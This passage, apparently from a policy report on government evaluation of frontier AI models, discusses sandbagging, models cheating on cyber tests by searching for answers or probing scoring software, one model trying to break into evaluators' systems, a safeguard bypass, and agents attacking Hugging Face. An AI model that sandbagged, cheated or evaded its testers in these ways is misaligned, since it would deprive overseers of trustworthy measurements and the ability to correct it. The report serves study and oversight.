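Training on one correct example was enough because the model already had the ability. The blue team ran out of time before it could try this training on Oak's hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it later, Oak's success rate rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 from the secret trigger, so the training brought out more than the model had been hiding. The training also raised one harmless model's score on a set of hard science questions by 10 points, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

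Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers remove any sandbagging by training the model on the tested task, instead of relying on detection. This makes sense for dangerous abilities, because a government that wants to know what a thief could do with the weights needs the highest score the model can reach, whatever the reason for a lower one. But the tester needs permission to train the model and correct answers to train it on, and open-ended research tasks may have no agreed correct answer. A programme that can use a model only through the public interface may be unable to use training, the method that worked best.

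The game may also make the method look better than it is. The red team trained its models to underperform, and a model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might resist being trained out of it. Such a model might also perform well whenever it suspected it was being trained and continue sandbagging elsewhere. But today's models would probably have to reason about when to sandbag, and a tester might catch them by reading that reasoning. The study had one blue team, and both sandbagging models came from the same base model, so it can't show how often a method would work in general.

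### Cheating

When a model cheats on a test, its score is usually too high. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that the rules forbid or that is outside the task's scope. AISI looked for cheating in its cyber tests, where common methods included searching the internet for solutions and probing the test software to see whether it would leak the answer. All five models it examined tried to cheat at least sometimes, without being prompted to.

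The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), which would mean GPT-5.4 cheated in about 67 and Mythos Preview in about 37. AISI treats its rates as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

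These figures count attempts to cheat, including failed ones. In 2025 CAISI, the US centre, searched its own old transcripts for cheating that had worked. It found successful cheating in 0.1% to 0.3% of transcripts on two public benchmarks and in 4.8% on an internal one, where models crashed a server instead of exploiting the flaw they were supposed to use. If a model appeared to solve 10% of the tasks in such a test, but 4.8% of all tasks were false successes, its real score would be about half the reported score.

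AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. CAISI describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly, and the more capable models generally cheated more. Both findings could be right, since a capable model has less need to cheat on a task it can solve.

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI therefore has people review transcripts for all the capability results it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results, but reviewers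 can only rule out cheating they are able to recognise.

Testers also have to decide how to score a run in which the model cheated. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested on its standard agent software. R&D World reports three estimates of the model's 50% time horizon:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon |
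|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The usual rule may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting the runs as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes tasks that the model may have found hard, which could make it look better. It also removed data from some of METR's most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The confidence interval for the middle estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

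The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. Testers can cut off internet access, protect the scoring program and state clearly what the rules forbid. CAISI also wants benchmark designers to specify which tools an agent may use, so that different testers apply the same rules. If the deadline doesn't allow a rerun, testers should publish the score under each way of counting the runs that used the loophole, as METR did. The test can't support a conclusion that holds if the score is 11 hours but not if it is 270.

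### Broken tests and bad grading

In its cheating study, AISI gave one model a task that was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A tester who looked only at the score would have recorded an ordinary failure.

The way a model is run may also cause a faulty result. Providers of the same model can set different limits on how much text it can read, and some may compress its weights to save money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. It also recommends starting with a few tasks, because a small trial can reveal a fault before testers have spent their budget.

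Wrong answer keys can make a rightly confident agent look overconfident. Researchers at Princeton found grading errors in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, that penalised agents for correct work. When a language model does the grading, people should check a sample of the answers it passed as well as those it failed.

### Too few runs

The early version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated office network in 3 of 10 attempts. It is natural to call this a 30% success rate, but ten attempts can't measure the rate that precisely. Wilson's formula gives a range of true rates that fit the result:

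(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. A more cautious method gives 7% to 65%. The result is therefore compatible with a model that usually fails and with one that usually succeeds.

The newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the older version. But if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. A tester needs about 80 runs to measure a rate near 30% to within 10 percentage points either way, and more than 300 to measure it to within 5.

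Small numbers are even more misleading when the count is zero. AISI's second sabotage study had 297 scenarios, and none of the four models sabotaged the research unprompted. If these were 297 independent trials, a model that sabotaged its work 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance (0.99^297) of never doing so in the study. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result would therefore rule out rates above roughly 1%, but not lower rates. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this limit.

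The 1% is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the true rate could be zero. But a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 cases in a million uses. A model with a rate of 0.5% would cause 5,000, and would have about a 23% chance of a clean result in the same test. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials.

Even the 1% limit is optimistic, because it treats the 297 scenarios as independent. AISI built them by combining a limited number of research aims and methods, so a model that behaves well in one is likely to behave well in similar ones. If the scenarios were equivalent to only 50 independent trials, the limit would be about 6%. The calculation also assumes that AISI would have noticed every case. If graders and reviewers caught only half of them, the 1% limit would become about 2%.

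Repeating the same tasks doesn't solve this problem. A thousand runs on ten tasks can show very precisely how a model does on those tasks, but little about how it would do on a different one. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, covers the statistics of such tests. ExecutiveGov reports that it highlights generalised linear mixed models, a type of regression that can separate differences between tasks from luck within a task. These models can quantify uncertainty more precisely, but only if the tester specifies them correctly.

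Testers should fix the number of runs in advance or use a stopping rule that doesn't depend on whether they like the result. Stopping as soon as a model crosses a threshold makes a lucky streak look like an ability. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running tests where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

### Why test scenarios are not a sample of real use

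All these calculations treat the scenarios as a random sample of the situations a model could face. An opinion pollster can draw names from a list of voters, but nobody has a list of every situation a model will face. Testers write scenarios about the dangers they have thought of, and often revise them until the model does something notable. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation between runs and, at best, for the choice of similar scenarios, but not for the difference between those scenarios and real use.

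This difference can skew the result in either direction. Suppose a model sabotages 5% of tasks that involve making its successor less protective of itself. If one real task in 10,000 is of that kind, the model will sabotage about five of them in every million tasks, but if one in 100 is, it will sabotage about 500. The test score is the same in both situations, so testers can't predict the number of incidents without knowing how common such tasks are. The model may also misbehave in situations that no tester has imagined, which this calculation leaves out.

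Companies could help by measuring how often the features of a test scenario occur in real use. Testers could then give common situations more weight and say which rare ones the estimate excludes. AISI's use of its own coding sessions is a small step in this direction, although staff at a government research institute are not typical users. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, says it is still an open question how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards. Until someone answers it, a propensity test is better for finding failures and comparing models than for forecasting how many incidents there will be.

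### What evaluators should state

A test is valid if it measures what the tester says it measures. Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of a model that answers mathematics problems correctly. The test measured only how many of those problems the model got right, but people may take the score as a measure of mathematical reasoning.

NIST published its draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the practices into three groups: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) covers them in more detail. Evaluators should choose benchmarks that fit the objective, document the settings, report the uncertainty, share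 details of the test and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. NIST also suggests that they consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as averages, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to ask for repeated runs of each task, the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, not just an average. An average doesn't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks, which users can plan around, or fails different ones each time. It also counts a badly formatted answer the same as a deleted database. The extra information seems essential in tests for severe dangers, because one destructive run in a hundred may matter more than the other 99.

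The International Network based its own guidance on the NIST draft. The Network asks evaluators to define what they are measuring, say what they have left out, and explain why the tasks are relevant to the real world. It also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down the experiments, approve them, and draft the report before they start work on the model.

Neither document covers the whole field. NIST limits its draft to automated benchmarks, and the network leaves out tests of agents, safeguards, propensities and uplift. NIST later released a broader draft, AI 200-2, for organisations that want to design their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). For now, a government that tests for scheming has to adapt rules written for simpler tests. An honest report on such a test should give:

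- the question the test was meant to answer, the exact definition of the behaviour, and the routes to harm it did not cover
- the version of the model, who was running it, its tools and computing budget, and whether its safeguards were on
- the number of different tasks and the number of runs on each, with an interval for every rate, including a rate of zero
- how often the model refused, cheated or mentioned a test, and how the result changes if testers score those runs differently
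- how many transcripts people read, how they chose them, and how often they disagreed with the automated grader
- any change to the plan after testing began, and the reason for it
- what the developer paid for, withheld or had the right to approve

The conclusion should also claim no more than the test supports. Testers can accurately say they found no sabotage in 297 simulated tasks, but to say that the model does not sabotage research, they would need evidence about situations they did not try and cases the graders might have missed.

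A test report should describe the developer's role, because the developer can affect what the testers are free to write. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The post was still unflattering to the model, so the review evidently didn't suppress the main finding. But readers know about the review only because METR disclosed it, and they can't see what it removed, if anything.

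## Deciding what to do with the results

A government with a worrying test result can respond in several ways, which get steadily harder on the developer:

- tell the developer privately what went wrong
- ask for or order stronger safeguards, then test them again
- limit the release to certain customers, such as companies that defend networks
- delay the release until the developer meets a condition
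- prohibit the release, or have the developer withdraw a model that is already public

The right response depends on the kind of danger, since a better filter does little to stop an agent from breaking rules inside the company that built it. Delaying the release helps only if someone uses the time, for example to fix the flaws the model has found.

### Who can make a developer act

The table shows which responses each government can require.

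| Response | UK | US now | EU | US under S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Can give it | Can give it | Can give it | Would have to give a formal report |
| Stronger safeguards | Can only ask | Can ask, with export controls as a threat | Can require them | Could only recommend them |
| Restricted release | Can only ask | Can require a licence for foreign users | Can require it | No new power |
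| Delay | Can only ask | Can ask, or hold back a licence | Can require it | Only until the developer cooperates |
| Prohibition or withdrawal | No power | No direct power | Can require it within the EU | Only if the developer doesn't cooperate |

The EU has the clearest powers. Its AI Office can evaluate models, order changes and interview a company's staff, AsiaOne reports. A company that sends the office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, according to Mondaq.

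On 11 September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

The Office's first known step was much milder. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent companies a "simple request for information" on 24 August, although Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. An EU order would also apply only to the European market. A developer could withdraw a model from Europe and keep using it in California, so the EU is better placed to protect its own users than to prevent an accident inside an American company.

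Britain can only persuade developers, though AISI can also brief ministers and warn the people who defend British networks.

S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would ban releases only by developers that refuse to cooperate. The Energy Department would also have to recommend ways to contain and reduce the risks it found, and its plan for Congress would have to recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements. A bad test result could therefore lead to a power to block releases, but only if Congress passed another law.

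### Claude Fable 5

American testing is voluntary, but the government has used export controls to restrict access to two models. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get an export licence before any foreign person could use them, inside or outside the United States (News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026)). Ten days earlier, the president had signed Order 14409, which rules out using its testing process to create a licensing requirement but does not limit the department's existing power over exports.

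Anthropic had only hours to comply with the restriction on foreigners. It couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models*. Even the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly lost access to Mythos.

The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said a "trusted partner" had found the bypass, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was.

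On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side described the technical changes at the time. Anthropic later said it had trained a better filter that blocked the behaviour in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 Access After Trump Administration Drops AI Controls*.

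An attacker who keeps trying can still get past a filter that blocks 99% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give the attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic could lower that chance by closing accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter.

This case shows that a government can change both a model's safeguards and its release, but not that a government test led to those changes. The bypass came from a company, and the government published no results of its own. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic mentioned an evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, but the public doesn't know what it involved.

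### GPT-5.6 and the developers' own decisions

Even less is publicly known about GPT-5.6. OpenAI delayed the model's full public launch at the government's request and first offered it to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The accounts of this decision mention no test result. The request may have followed a test, or officials may have wanted more time after the trouble with Fable 5.

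OpenAI complied but said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". Sam Altman, its chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked the government "picking the customers". He has a commercial interest, but the complaint is reasonable, because officials who choose who gets a powerful model first can favour some firms over their competitors.

Developers also hold models back without being ordered to. In April, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview's hacking ability too dangerous for general release and gave the model only to selected companies, so that they could strengthen their defences. In August, OpenAI slowed its model training to improve security after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report cited by Jake Taylor, a founder of the US testing centre.

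AISI was testing Mythos Preview in the same month that Anthropic limited the model's release. AISI's results may have influenced that decision, or Anthropic may have based it on its own tests. When a developer follows private advice, the public often doesn't find out, so the known cases probably understate the effect of government testing. A testing body could show its effect without describing any flaw by publishing how many problems it reported to each developer, how many the developer fixed, and how many of the fixes still worked when it retested them.

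### When to test

Order 14409 and S. 2938 tie their main consequences to a model leaving the company. The 2026 incidents happened during testing, so a test in the last month before release would have come too late to prevent them.

*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) calls today's evaluations "end-of-line" tests and compares them to inspecting a finished computer chip, which can show that the chip failed but not which production step went wrong. Chipmakers also measure at each step, while they can still correct the process. Taylor wants government engineers to work alongside developers' teams and measure models during development in the same way. He says the centre he helped set up in 2023 lacked the money and access to do this.

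The Hugging Face attack supports his argument. OpenAI realised that its own tests were responsible only five days after Hugging Face had noticed the break-in and stopped it. Government engineers inside OpenAI might have made the connection sooner, but only if they had access to the right logs.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that developers fund a standards body and voluntarily give it models up to 30 days before launch. Such a body could pay good salaries and start quickly. But Taylor objects that the companies would be paying for their own measurement, and testing this close to release would also miss harm during training and internal use.

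The US government has issued advice on these earlier stages. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's rules or oversight. These incidents can occur during development, testing or use, and they count even if they affect nobody outside the company. The advice also covers near-misses.

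National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that developers assess the risks before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and start only if senior leaders find those risks acceptable. It also recommends that they work with outside auditors and voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA. The right time to intervene is before the work starts, but a company under pressure can ignore all of this advice, and the leaders who judge the risks also want the model finished.

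A government could combine these approaches by asking a different question at each stage:

| Stage | Main danger | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | The agent gets out of its training environment | People and other AI systems attack the containment |
| During training | Ability grows unnoticed | Short automated tests on saved copies of the model |
| Before wide internal use | The agent exceeds its permissions or sabotages work | Full tests of ability and behaviour, with the company's real tools |
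| Before release | Customers misuse the model | Attacks on the safeguards |
| After release | Updates or new tools add abilities | The short tests again |

A low score during training provides little reassurance, because a half-trained model may do badly on a task that the finished one can do. Continuous testing would take more people than CAISSI has, so the company could run the short tests itself. Government staff could check a sample and do a full evaluation when a score crosses an agreed level. Government engineers who spend years inside one company may come to see it as their own, so the government should rotate them.

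### Who checks the government's judgement

The director of the NSA both sets the American standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch mistakes. A broken benchmark task could lead to a dangerous model being cleared, and the agency that wrote the task would be reviewing its own work.

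Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as assessors. Several already have secure facilities and work on AI and cybersecurity for the government, and the centres don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which would partly answer Altman's complaint.

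These centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. An assessor that relies on the department for contracts might hesitate to say the NSA's benchmark is bad. Liu's plan would still be an improvement, especially if the assessors could report their disagreements to Congress.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the EU's AI Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The experts offer a view from outside the Commission, but their usefulness will depend on what evidence they can see and whether they can publish disagreements.

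CAISI's independence looks weaker, since its officials now report informally to the White House. In April, a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to help the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

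Even with more money, a testing body would be less useful if its staff expected to lose their jobs over an unwelcome result. A fixed term for the director and a rule that political officials can't edit technical findings would reduce that risk.

### What CAISSI has stopped publishing

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. But the centre had issued the advice on control incidents with two other agencies on 16 October, and NIST released its draft on measuring uplift on 24 November. The AP report is consistent with both publications if "research" means results on particular models.

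In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented Order 14409, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times. They also had it take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre kept testing models internally. ExecutiveGov reports that the October advice drew on the centre's experience of running secure tests.

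There was at least one exception. In July the centre and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with scores for American models for comparison. Scale AI published the results of its chemistry benchmark as its own, so they don't count as another exception.

CAISI still publishes methods, but it seems to have largely stopped publishing assessments of American models. Good methods help companies run better tests, but they don't help a hospital decide whether to prepare for a new kind of attack or help Congress judge whether voluntary testing works. The White House said in August that the framework under the order was complete, so the original reason for the halt should no longer have applied by November.

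### The case for secrecy

Some results should stay secret for a while. If a model finds a flaw in the software that runs hospitals, publishing the flaw before the hospitals have a fix would help attackers. A detailed report on a model's abilities could also show foreign spies which company's weights are most worth stealing. Developers may share more if they know that an embarrassing result won't immediately appear in the press.

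Taylor rejects the general argument that publishing what a government tests for shows adversaries what to evade. He points to cryptography, where the US government uses public algorithms that people trust partly because anyone can check them.

The comparison with encryption supports publishing test methods more than publishing the tasks themselves. A good encryption method stays secure after everyone has read it, because the user keeps the key secret. Test questions lose much of their value once published, and some would be dangerous in themselves. Taylor's proposal allows for this by including a public set of evaluations alongside the classified one.

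A government could publish its verdict and the basic design of the test while keeping the tasks private. It could withhold the details of a flaw until the developer has fixed it or a set period has passed. Without a deadline, officials could keep embarrassing results secret indefinitely.

### A worked decision

Suppose a government gets three results on an unreleased model. With its safeguards off, the model broke into a well-defended simulated network in 9 of 10 runs. It committed no sabotage in 300 simulated research tasks. In 120 of those tasks, it wrote that it might be in a test.

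The hacking result is strong enough to act on. A 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 60% to 98%, and even a model that succeeded 60% of the time would be dangerous if a patient criminal used it. The model's suspicions matter little here, because testers had openly asked it to attack.

The sabotage result is much weaker. If the government counts only the 180 tasks in which the model voiced no suspicion, it can rule out sabotage rates above about 1.7%, assuming that the tasks are independent and the reviewers caught every case. If a company gave its agents 50,000 similar tasks a month, more than 800 could still involve sabotage. The model may also have suspected a test in some of the 180 tasks without writing it down.

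The government should make separate decisions about internal use, release and the weights.

The company can use the model internally for ordinary work on machines that can reach only approved sites. A person should approve any change the model makes to monitoring software or to its successor's training. The company should also be able to shut the model down without its cooperation, and should practise doing so.

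The government should ask for a limited release to network defenders, chosen by published criteria, while testers attack the safeguards. Before the testing starts, everyone should agree on a rule, such as widening the release if skilled testers find no general way around the safeguards in 300 hours. The hacking result alone doesn't justify a permanent ban, because customers would get a model with its safeguards on.

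**Weights.** The company shouldn't publish these, because nobody could reverse the decision.

Meanwhile, testers should remove from the 120 tasks whatever made the model suspicious, then rerun them. If they confirm any sabotage, the company should take the model off safety research until it understands the cause. If they find none and the model expresses less suspicion, the government can be somewhat more confident, but the company should keep its controls on internal use.

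The developer might refuse. The EU could require stronger safeguards for a model on its market. The US could threaten export controls, though the Fable 5 case suggests they would be a crude tool. Britain could only ask again and warn its network defenders. The limits on internal use would be the hardest to enforce. No government has publicly used a power to impose them, and S. 2938 would not create such a power.
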